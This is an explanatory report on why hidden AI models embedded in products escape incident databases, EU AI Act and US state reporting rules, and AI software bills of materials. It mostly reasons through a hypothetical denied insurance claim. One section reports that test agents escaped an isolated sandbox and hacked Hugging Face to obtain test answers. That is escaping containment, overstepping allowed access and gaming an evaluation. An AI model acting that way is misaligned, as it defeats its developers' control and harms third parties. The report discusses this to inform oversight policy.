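| OECD monitor | Harms, and hazards that could lead to harm | News that software selects | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring) | Mostly whatever the summary mentions |
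| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Public sources, chosen by hand | Over 1,100 not in the AIID (September, estimated) | System and sector |
| MIT tracker | AIID incidents, reclassified | The AIID | 1,366 incidents (March) | Developer, cause, type of risk |
| Agent Incident Registry | Harms and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents | 17 kinds of public source | 487 records (September) | Vendor, capabilities, autonomy, causal role |

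### Entering the denied claim

Suppose a journalist investigates the denied insurance claim and reports what firms A, B and C each did. An AIID editor could record most of this. The insurer would go in the "deployer" field. The "developer" field covers anyone who built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology, so firm C belongs there, and B and A probably do too. C's model would go under "implicated systems", which accepts both products and models.

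If A, B and C were all listed as developers, the fields would not show which firm supplied which. Atherton and McGregor warn users not to infer a partnership between two organisations just because they appear in the same incident. Editors can record a relationship between organisations, but must do so separately.

There is also no field for the model's version. An editor could put the version in the model's name or in the description, but researchers could not rely on finding it there. The model's role, returning a consistency number, would also have to go in the description, which is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters.

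The AIID uses "deployer" for anyone who intentionally used the system, including attackers. In one incident, it lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore re-identified the providers and deployers from the original articles.

A real article would probably say only that the insurer used "an AI tool". Atherton and McGregor tell editors to name the product or model when it is known and to leave out routine "Unknown" tags, although editors have used an entry called *Unknown generative AI tools* as an implicated system. A reader usually can't tell from a blank whether nobody knew the model or nobody looked for it. Editors do not have to go back and research the systems in older records, so some blanks may only reflect the age of the record.

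In an older version of the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, almost half of the incidents had an unknown developer. The developer can also be unknown when a scammer makes a deepfake with an unidentified tool, so this figure doesn't measure how many incidents involve hidden components.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, explains that outside observers generally can't tell which model a system uses. In Hoffmann's example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer and the insurer is the deployer. The developer and deployer fields work well for this two-firm chain, but less well when there are two more firms in between.

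The case passes the AIID's test only if the insurer would have paid the claim without the model's low number. Even a full article might not establish this, and the editor would have to rely on its allegations with no way to check them.

The OECD monitor uses a language model instead of an editor to write the summary and fill in details such as the harm, severity and country from three news articles. Firm C's model might appear in the summary if the articles named it. But articles must carry an AI tag to reach the monitor, so a story about unfair claim denials that never mentioned AI would probably not be included.

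The case would probably not qualify for the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues exclude non-generative classifiers that make eligibility or ranking decisions. Such classifiers sort or score cases without producing text or images. If firm C's model is a language model, this exclusion doesn't apply, but the case would still need a feature specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. A single call to the model that returns a number might not have one.

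The registry handles missing information better than the AIID does. It has an explicit value for "unknown", so readers can count the records whose sources lack a given detail. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

### Would a better form help?

The AIID already has optional classification schemes that could hold more detail. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme covers what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. It lets editors mark each label as "known" or "potential", so they could record a language model as a possible cause. But Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill them in inconsistently.

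Some proposals would introduce standard reporting forms. The OECD's common reporting framework, for example, has 29 criteria, and the OECD plans to let people use them to submit reports to its monitor. The monitor already fills in some criteria from the news, such as the country, the industry and the people affected.

Dixon and Frase (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a shorter set of components for a mandatory reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Dixon and Frase include near misses, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

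Technical data is the most useful of the CSET components for a hidden model, and the hardest to get from a newspaper. A firm could supply it, but only for its own part of the chain. If the insurer had to report the denied claim, it could describe the harm and the circumstances in detail but would have almost nothing to enter about the model. Firm B could name the model but would not know there was an incident to report. A better form would therefore help most if several firms could add to the same report.

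### Why hidden models drop out of the count

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a database, each of which removes some harms. In simplified form, someone has to notice the harm, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, someone has to publish an account, and the database has to index it.

Suppose chatbots cause 1,000 harms, and the chances of passing the four steps are 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, and each is the chance of passing a step after passing the earlier ones. The database would then contain

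1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 36 entries.

Now suppose that hidden models also cause 1,000 harms, but that people recognise AI in only 5% of the harms they notice. If the other chances stay the same, the database would contain

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 2 entries.

Someone who compared the totals would conclude that chatbots cause 18 times as much harm, but in this example chatbots and hidden models cause the same amount. They also couldn't calculate the number of harms from the two entries, which could come from 1,000 harms with a recognition rate of 5% or from about 56 harms with a recognition rate of 90%. To do that, they would need the recognition rate for hidden models, which nobody has measured.

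People are probably also more likely to notice that something is wrong with a shocking chatbot reply than with a slightly high insurance premium, and the reply makes a better news story. Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that is unlikely to reach a database, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No individual can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

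In a recent AIID incident, by contrast, an AI medical scribe, a program that writes notes during appointments, reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record. The patient had been asked to consent to AI transcription at the start of the appointment, so they had an obvious reason to suspect the scribe once they saw the error.

Comparing one year with the next can avoid some of these problems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if a database misses the same share of harms every year, the trend can be right even though the totals are wrong. For hidden models, though, that share could easily change. If a new disclosure law raised recognition from 5% to 10%, the two entries would become four, and harm would appear to have doubled even if the actual amount had stayed the same.

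### What companies tell their investors

Companies could fill some of these gaps. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether companies listed on US stock markets do so, since these companies have to file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

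| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases.

The researchers probably missed few disclosures. They read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing new. The line between the first two categories is less certain, and a later review moved one General Motors case into the first, bringing its total to five. Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger set of incidents and a different method, and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

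The original four were one Zillow incident, two General Motors incidents and one Meta incident. Zillow's is the closest to an embedded component, because the company had used an algorithm to run a business buying and selling homes. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing that business. It lost its own money and had to explain the loss to its shareholders, but when a hidden model harms a customer, the loss may never appear in the company's accounts.

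The companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and a single wrong output from a chatbot rarely does, so these results don't show that they broke the law. The results are also weak evidence about insurers or small software vendors, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the 307 incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla had to leave out 57% of the incidents they started with. In 398 cases the AIID named only individuals or generic actors, and in another 400 the researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. Some of these incidents presumably involve anonymous scammers, who would not appear in any securities filing. But when the database doesn't identify a company, nobody can use it to check what that company disclosed.

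### Why firms avoid writing incidents down

Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID and co-wrote its editorial guide, had expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents. Eight years after starting work on the project, McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this hasn't happened and puts much of the blame on legal liability.

A person who sues for damages has to show that they were harmed. An incident report describes a harm and often explains what caused it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. A more candid and detailed report would be more useful both to the company's engineers and to someone suing the company. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

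Companies still collect related information through user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as an incident report without describing anything as a harm. Firm B might have a ticket noting that the model gives low consistency numbers to people who write in short sentences. That ticket could be the best available evidence about the denied claim, but it would not mention a claim, a denial or an injury, and nobody outside B would know to ask for it.

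McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing corporate liability. This could make products safer, but it could also leave an injured person less evidence to find. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already have ways to share information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. Other incidents, such as wrongly denied claims, would have to wait.

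This account draws on McGregor's experience and conversations rather than on a survey of companies. It convincingly explains the silence of firms that know their model has caused harm, but not that of firms A, B and C, which have never heard of the claimant's problem. When components are hidden, firms' ignorance may keep more incidents out of the databases than their caution does, though nobody has measured either.

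### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, even if the database is unrepresentative. Hoffmann studied more than 200 AIID incidents and identified six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. One of the six is "integration harm", an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting. The CV-reading program that discriminates only when combined with a certain ranking algorithm and cut-off would be an example. Hoffmann suspects that the AIID underrepresents such harms because they are less spectacular than deliberate misuse.

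The records can also reveal gaps in safety testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, so InjecAgent does not test for any of them. Of those failures, 87 caused real harm.

An investigator can also search for earlier incidents involving the same product. Similar reports would not prove what happened in a new case, but they could suggest what to look for and which company to ask. This works better for a product such as ClaimCenter than for an unidentified model behind it, because the investigator needs a name to search for.

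Like MAUDE, the databases can't provide a rate of harm, because they don't record how often people use each system. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with chatbots and self-harm. Matching AIID incidents rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and other sources, the researchers estimated that US conversations with harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which people sought help related to self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, even as recorded incidents increased.

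Those estimates are rough, and they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They were possible only because OpenAI had published how often such conversations occur and how well its models respond. The equivalent figures for firm C's model would be the number of insurance claims it helped to score and the number that insurers wrongly denied as a result. Firm B could count the scored claims from its own records, but nobody in the chain is counting the wrongful denials.

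## Which rules require firms to disclose or report a model inside a product?

Incident databases depend on what people choose to publish. A legal duty to disclose or report could reveal harms that journalists don't cover, and the EU and several American states have passed laws that impose such duties. None of these laws would currently reveal the model in the denied insurance claim. The EU's rules on telling people about AI mostly concern chatbots and generated content, and its main incident-reporting rule won't apply to any systems until December 2027. The American laws concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

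### Telling people about AI

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages, and its main disclosure duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026 (summarised in Paul, Weiss, 2026). Suppliers of AI systems must make sure that people who interact directly with a system know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or to categorise them by biometric data must tell those people. Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes or text on matters of public interest must disclose that the content is AI-generated.

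The notice has to be easy to find. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July, a line buried in the terms and conditions or a manual is unlikely to be enough.

In the insurance example, firm C's model processed the claimant's text but never replied, so the claimant probably did not interact with it directly. Its output was a single number, which hardly counts as synthetic text, and nobody published that number. The model therefore seems to fall outside all four duties.

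Small changes to the product could create a duty to disclose. If the insurer replaced its claim form with a chatbot, the claimant would have to be told that it was AI. If firm B inferred from a phone recording that the claimant was lying, the insurer would probably have to tell the claimant, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data such as a voice. No notice would be required if B put the same number into the same formula without using the voice.

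Even where Article 50 applies, it only helps people learn that AI is present, since the notice does not have to name the model. The notice could also mislead, because a claimant who learns that the insurer's chatbot is AI may assume that no other AI is involved.

Two other EU rules come closer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, but the only insurance uses it includes are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A fraud score for a home insurance claim does not appear to qualify, and this part of the Act does not apply until December 2027.

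The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires firms that make significant decisions solely by automated means to tell people about those decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The claimant's denial could qualify, because the software issued it without human review. The notice would give the claimant a reason to ask whether a model was involved, but it would not establish that one was, because the GDPR would require the same notice if the software used only hand-written rules.

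### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 requires the "provider" of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise products in the country where the incident happened. Under the Act, the provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. When a model is embedded in a product, the provider will usually be the integrator rather than the firm that trained the model. In the insurance example, B would be the provider of the fraud-scoring system, while C only supplies a model for it.

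Under the Act, a serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

The full text, *Article 73*, sets three deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

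- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it does not have to prove that the AI system contributed to the incident before reporting.

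After reporting, the provider must investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. The rule suits a firm that controls its whole product, but B does not control C's hosted model. C could update it without notice the day after B's report and change the evidence.

The deadlines also do little good if nobody recognises the incident. Article 26 will require deployers to inform the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident, but an insurer that wrongly believes it has caught a fraud will not identify one.

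The Commission published draft guidance on these duties and a reporting template in September 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the template extensive and notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

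Under the draft, infringements of fundamental rights would be reportable only if they were large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). One wrongly denied claim would not count, but a model that systematically marked down people with imperfect grammar might. It is also unclear whether the denial is "serious harm to property", since the burst pipe ruined the kitchen.

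Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single failures with a simple chain from cause to harm. The article is about interacting AI agents, but the criticism also applies to the insurance example, where no firm had an obvious malfunction to report.

For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements. If a model in a scanner injures a patient, the report will go through the medical device reporting system instead.

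### What the 2026 amendment left in force

The rules for high-risk systems were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed most of them. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amendment's preamble describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

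The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but does not yet cover any systems. A regulator could argue that a recruitment tool is already high-risk because Annex III lists it, but would be relying on a classification rule that does not yet apply. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting among the duties of the delayed high-risk regime.

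Many products will stay outside the rules even after December 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the preamble, one unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years under this exemption, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

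Embedded models make this exemption hard to apply. Suppose the hiring tool calls a hosted model, and in 2028 the provider updates that model without announcing it. The product may now rank applicants differently, even though the integrator has not changed its own code. If the update counts as a significant change in design, the integrator has new legal duties but no way of knowing about them.

Guidance from the European Commission could settle this question. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists what the Commission planned to develop during 2026, including guidance on substantial modifications, serious incidents and responsibilities along the AI value chain. In July, the law firm Paul, Weiss still expected the value-chain guidelines by the end of the third quarter. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of either the incident guidance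 or the value-chain guidelines.

A firm can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even if Annex III lists the use, when the system poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Many embedded components perform such tasks, such as extracting dates from a CV. The exception does not cover systems that profile people.

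A firm that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it. An applicant or a journalist may therefore be able to find the system in the database even if the firm never has to report an incident.

### What suppliers must tell integrators

Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The amendment allows fines for breaching the Article 25 duty.

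Annex III would cover the insurance example if B's score set the price of a health policy instead of flagging fraud. B would then need an agreement with C, and could use it to get advance notice of updates and access to records of past model calls. Article 25 does not specifically mention either, so B would have to negotiate for them. A small integrator may get little from a large model provider beyond its standard terms.

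Article 25 also covers a firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using it for a new purpose. That firm takes over the legal duties, and the original supplier must provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a customer who ignores that restriction may have the least information about what it is using.

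Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it would not require anyone to tell the insurer or its customers about C. To learn about C, they would have to rely on other rules or on whatever the insurer's contracts require.

### Rules for the largest models

Separate rules cover firms that train the most powerful models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

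A voluntary code of practice explains how firms can comply. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. Under the code, a firm's report should also identify the model and describe the evidence of its involvement, which would help establish which model was involved and whether it contributed to the incident. If C's model is large enough, C would have to report serious incidents in products built on it, but it could report only the incidents it learned about.

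California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a much higher threshold. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

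California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reports need to include little more than the date and a short summary.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, showed how much these thresholds matter. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

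OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with some of their safeguards turned off, in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that an AI model was involved, but it learned which model it was only because OpenAI volunteered the information.

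California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Arnold and Llerena had already shown how an incident could fall below it. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably met the condition that the test not be designed to elicit the behavior. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to satisfy.

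OpenAI notified the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The EU code expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even those with fewer than 50 casualties.

The notification also gave regulators a reason to ask more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

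Arnold and Llerena argue that the American laws get the order wrong, because a developer must report an incident only after deciding that it involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, and the report is supposed to help answer those questions. With a hidden component there is an earlier problem, since the insurer doesn't know there is a model to report.

### Security reports that do not depend on recognising AI

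The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not depend on whether a product contains AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

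The duty extends to products that were already on the market, although most of the Act's other requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own rules. It also generally does not cover software that customers use purely as an online service, unless the online part is necessary for a product that the manufacturer sells.

If the attack on Hugging Face had happened after 11 September, the maker of the vulnerable software would probably have had to report the vulnerability once it learned of the attack. The maker would not have needed to know that an AI agent had exploited the vulnerability. The Act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and lawyers might disagree about whether that covers these agents, which were looking for test answers.

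A report of this kind could help an investigator if someone had tampered with an embedded model or stolen its access keys, but it would not help the claimant, because a secure product can still produce a wrong fraud score.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | In force | Why it misses the denied claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, from December 2027 | Home insurance claims are not a listed use |
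| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes | C never hears of the denial, and the harm is probably too small |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes | No injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 | Same definition as California's |
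| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | 24 hours | Yes, for reporting | Nobody attacked anything |

### Should more firms have to report?

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law covers too few firms. The law applies to models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would rather consider how much autonomy a system has, what tools it can use and where people use it. They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of firms that put a model to use, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what happens to the models after release.

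Matias and Zhang are mainly concerned with AI agents, but their argument about the chain also applies to the insurance example. If B had downloaded a model and run it on its own servers, C would have no record of the claim. Only B and the firms after it could report anything. Matias and Zhang also warn that there are no established standards for AI incident reports, so widening the duty now could produce many reports that nobody can compare.

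Firms object that reporting is expensive, and the EU has partly accepted this by delaying its own rules. Regulators could also receive too many reports to use. A&O Shearman's discussion of the draft EU guidance raises the problem of reporting fatigue. Including near misses would add to that problem, but GovAI wants them to be reportable, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents because they could have caused harm.

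A hypothetical example shows why the objection is serious. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims a year, and a model embedded in its software caused 50 of those denials. If the insurer had to report every wrongful denial, 950 of the 1,000 reports would cover denials the model didn't cause. If it had to report only the denials a model caused, it would report none, because it doesn't know its software contains a model.

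Regular totals would take less work to report and be more informative. Arnold and Llerena suggest that frontier developers could report periodically, and that laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports. The insurer could likewise report how many denials it later reversed and how many of those came from a high fraud score. If the reversal rate for denials caused by high fraud scores rose from 1% to 5% in the month after a silent update, B would have good reason to look at the model.

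This would work only if the totals reached B. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends getting timely, actionable information to the right recipients in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Forum's existing information-sharing agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities at the frontier companies. The agreement was not designed for firms such as a home insurer with an unusual number of successful appeals.

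A duty to pass such totals to the supplier of the score would probably cost less than a full report to a regulator, and the insurer would not have to diagnose the problem. But B would still have to pass the warning on to C, and the insurer could not check that B had done so without knowing that C's model was in the product.

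## Can a list of software components show which models a product uses?

The insurer could have learned about firm C's model from a component list before anyone filed a claim, if B had listed the model and A had passed the list on. Software firms already make machine-readable lists of the components in their software, called *software bills of materials* (SBOMs), for security reasons. An *SBOM for AI* adds entries for models, datasets and data flows. Governments published guidance on both in 2026. The lists can work well for a model that a firm downloads and ships with its product. For a hosted model, they can usually include little more than a name and an address, and only if someone remembers to add them.

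### How firms make and use SBOMs

A developer who adds one library to a program usually gets several more, because that library relies on others. Most projects contain a file that names the libraries the developer chose, and a package manager downloads them and everything they need. An SBOM generator can read such files and record each component's name and version, and which components it needs. Others run while the developer builds the program, or examine the finished product. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) asks whoever makes an SBOM to state the stage at which they made it, because the results can differ.

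Security teams use SBOMs mainly to find faulty components. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a free Java library called Log4j, and firms around the world had to work out which of their products contained the library. A firm with good SBOMs can search them for the library's name and the affected versions. Suppliers can then state in security advisories whether each product is at risk, since a product may contain a library without using the faulty part.

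The same search would be valuable for models. Suppose someone discovered that C's model gives low consistency numbers to people who write in short sentences. If every firm listed the models it used, an investigator could trace the model to B's fraud score, then to A's claims software, and then to every insurer that had bought the software. Those insurers could review their denials without waiting for anyone to complain.

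But the search fails if the lists don't show how components are connected, and many don't. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 78,612 SBOMs that developers had stored in public code repositories. Of the 77,092 that were readable, 52.9% left out the field for dependency relationships. Nearly half of all the files came from a single automated project that ran several generators over public code in 2022. Excluding that project's files, 42.3% left out the field. Some generators almost always recorded the relationships and others never did, so two SBOMs for the same program could look completely different.

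Treating a gap in such a list as evidence is risky. In a small demonstration with 18 SBOMs, Zięba-Kozarzewski used a program that ignored a vulnerability if the list showed no path from the product to the faulty component. The program dismissed 5 of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, including Log4Shell. The lists included the faulty components but didn't link them to the product. Zięba-Kozarzewski deliberately withheld the official record of exploited vulnerabilities from the program, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

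An SBOM's author can reduce this risk by declaring whether the list is complete. CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, has a field for this, but only 59 of the 61,691 CycloneDX files used it.

### The general guidance of July 2026

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and 17 international partner organisations published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) on 29 July 2026. They replace US guidance from 2021 and do not create legal requirements. For each component, an SBOM should give the name, version, producer, licence, at least one identifier, and its relationships to other components. It should also include a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered.

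The 2021 guidance called only for top-level dependencies, the components that a product uses directly. The new version calls for every component, including the indirect ones that other components bring in. The author can put everything in one list or link to other firms' lists, but linking only works if the recipient can open those lists. For example, if A linked to B's list but B kept it confidential, the insurer would learn nothing about C.

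When a required detail is missing, the author should say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The 2021 version did not separate the two. An investigator has to get an unknown detail from another firm, but a court may be able to order the author to release a withheld one.

The guidance is less clear about whether a model belongs on the list. It says components can include AI systems and online services, but it allows authors to leave out "non-code files". A model file consists mostly of numbers, so a supplier could argue that it is data and omit it.

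CISA acknowledges that AI and cloud software may need additional elements, but adds none for either. It says online services change so often that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. C's silent updates are an example of such changes.

According to the guidance, a firm should be able to conclude that a newly discovered vulnerability doesn't affect it if the faulty component isn't on the list. This is a sensible goal for libraries, but the same conclusion would be unsafe for models today, because whoever compiled the list may have classed the model as data or never known about it.

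### The G7's minimum elements for AI

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission had already written separate guidance for AI, published on 12 May 2026 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had outlined the idea a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new elements are voluntary and meant to be used alongside the general ones. The French agency, ANSSI, expects them to change as AI develops, according to its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

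The guidance groups the elements into seven clusters:

- **Metadata:** who made the list, when, and with what tool
- **System-level properties:** the AI system as a whole, including its components and how data moves between them
- **Models:** what each model is, who produced it, how they trained it, and its known limitations
- **Dataset properties:** where the data came from, what it contains, and how sensitive it is
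- **Infrastructure:** the software and hardware needed to run the system
- **Security properties:** protections, certifications, and where to look up known vulnerabilities
- **Key performance indicators:** security test results and operating figures such as uptime

The models cluster contains most of what an investigator needs to identify a model. It includes a human-readable name and an *identifier* for looking the model up in databases. The identifier can be a standard code or one that an organisation uses internally. The *version* is whatever the model's producer uses to mark a change. If the producer doesn't provide one, the list's author should write "unknown". A separate timestamp records the model's most recent update.

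The *hash* can cover the model file or related files. Here too, an author who doesn't have the file should mark the hash as unknown.

A hosted model can also appear under *system data flow*, a system-level property that describes where data comes from and where it goes. The examples given include the APIs of external services. This may be the most useful entry for finding a hidden model, because an integrator can fill it in from its own code without help from the model provider.

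If B followed the guidance, its list might include these entries. The product names, version number and date are invented.

| Element | B's entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author and timestamp | Firm B, 12 January 2026 |
| System name and version | ClaimCheck Score 8.2 |
| Model name | C-Text |
| Model identifier | c-text-latest (C's own identifier) |
| Model version | Unknown (C does not provide one) |
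| Model producer | Firm C |
| Model hash value | Unknown (B does not have the model file) |
| System data flow | Claim text → B's server → C's external API → consistency number → B's formula → fraud score → customer's software |

The insurer would learn a lot from this table, including that a model reads its customers' claims. It would also see that B doesn't know exactly which model. B has followed the guidance, but the entry would still be correct if C replaced the model the next day.

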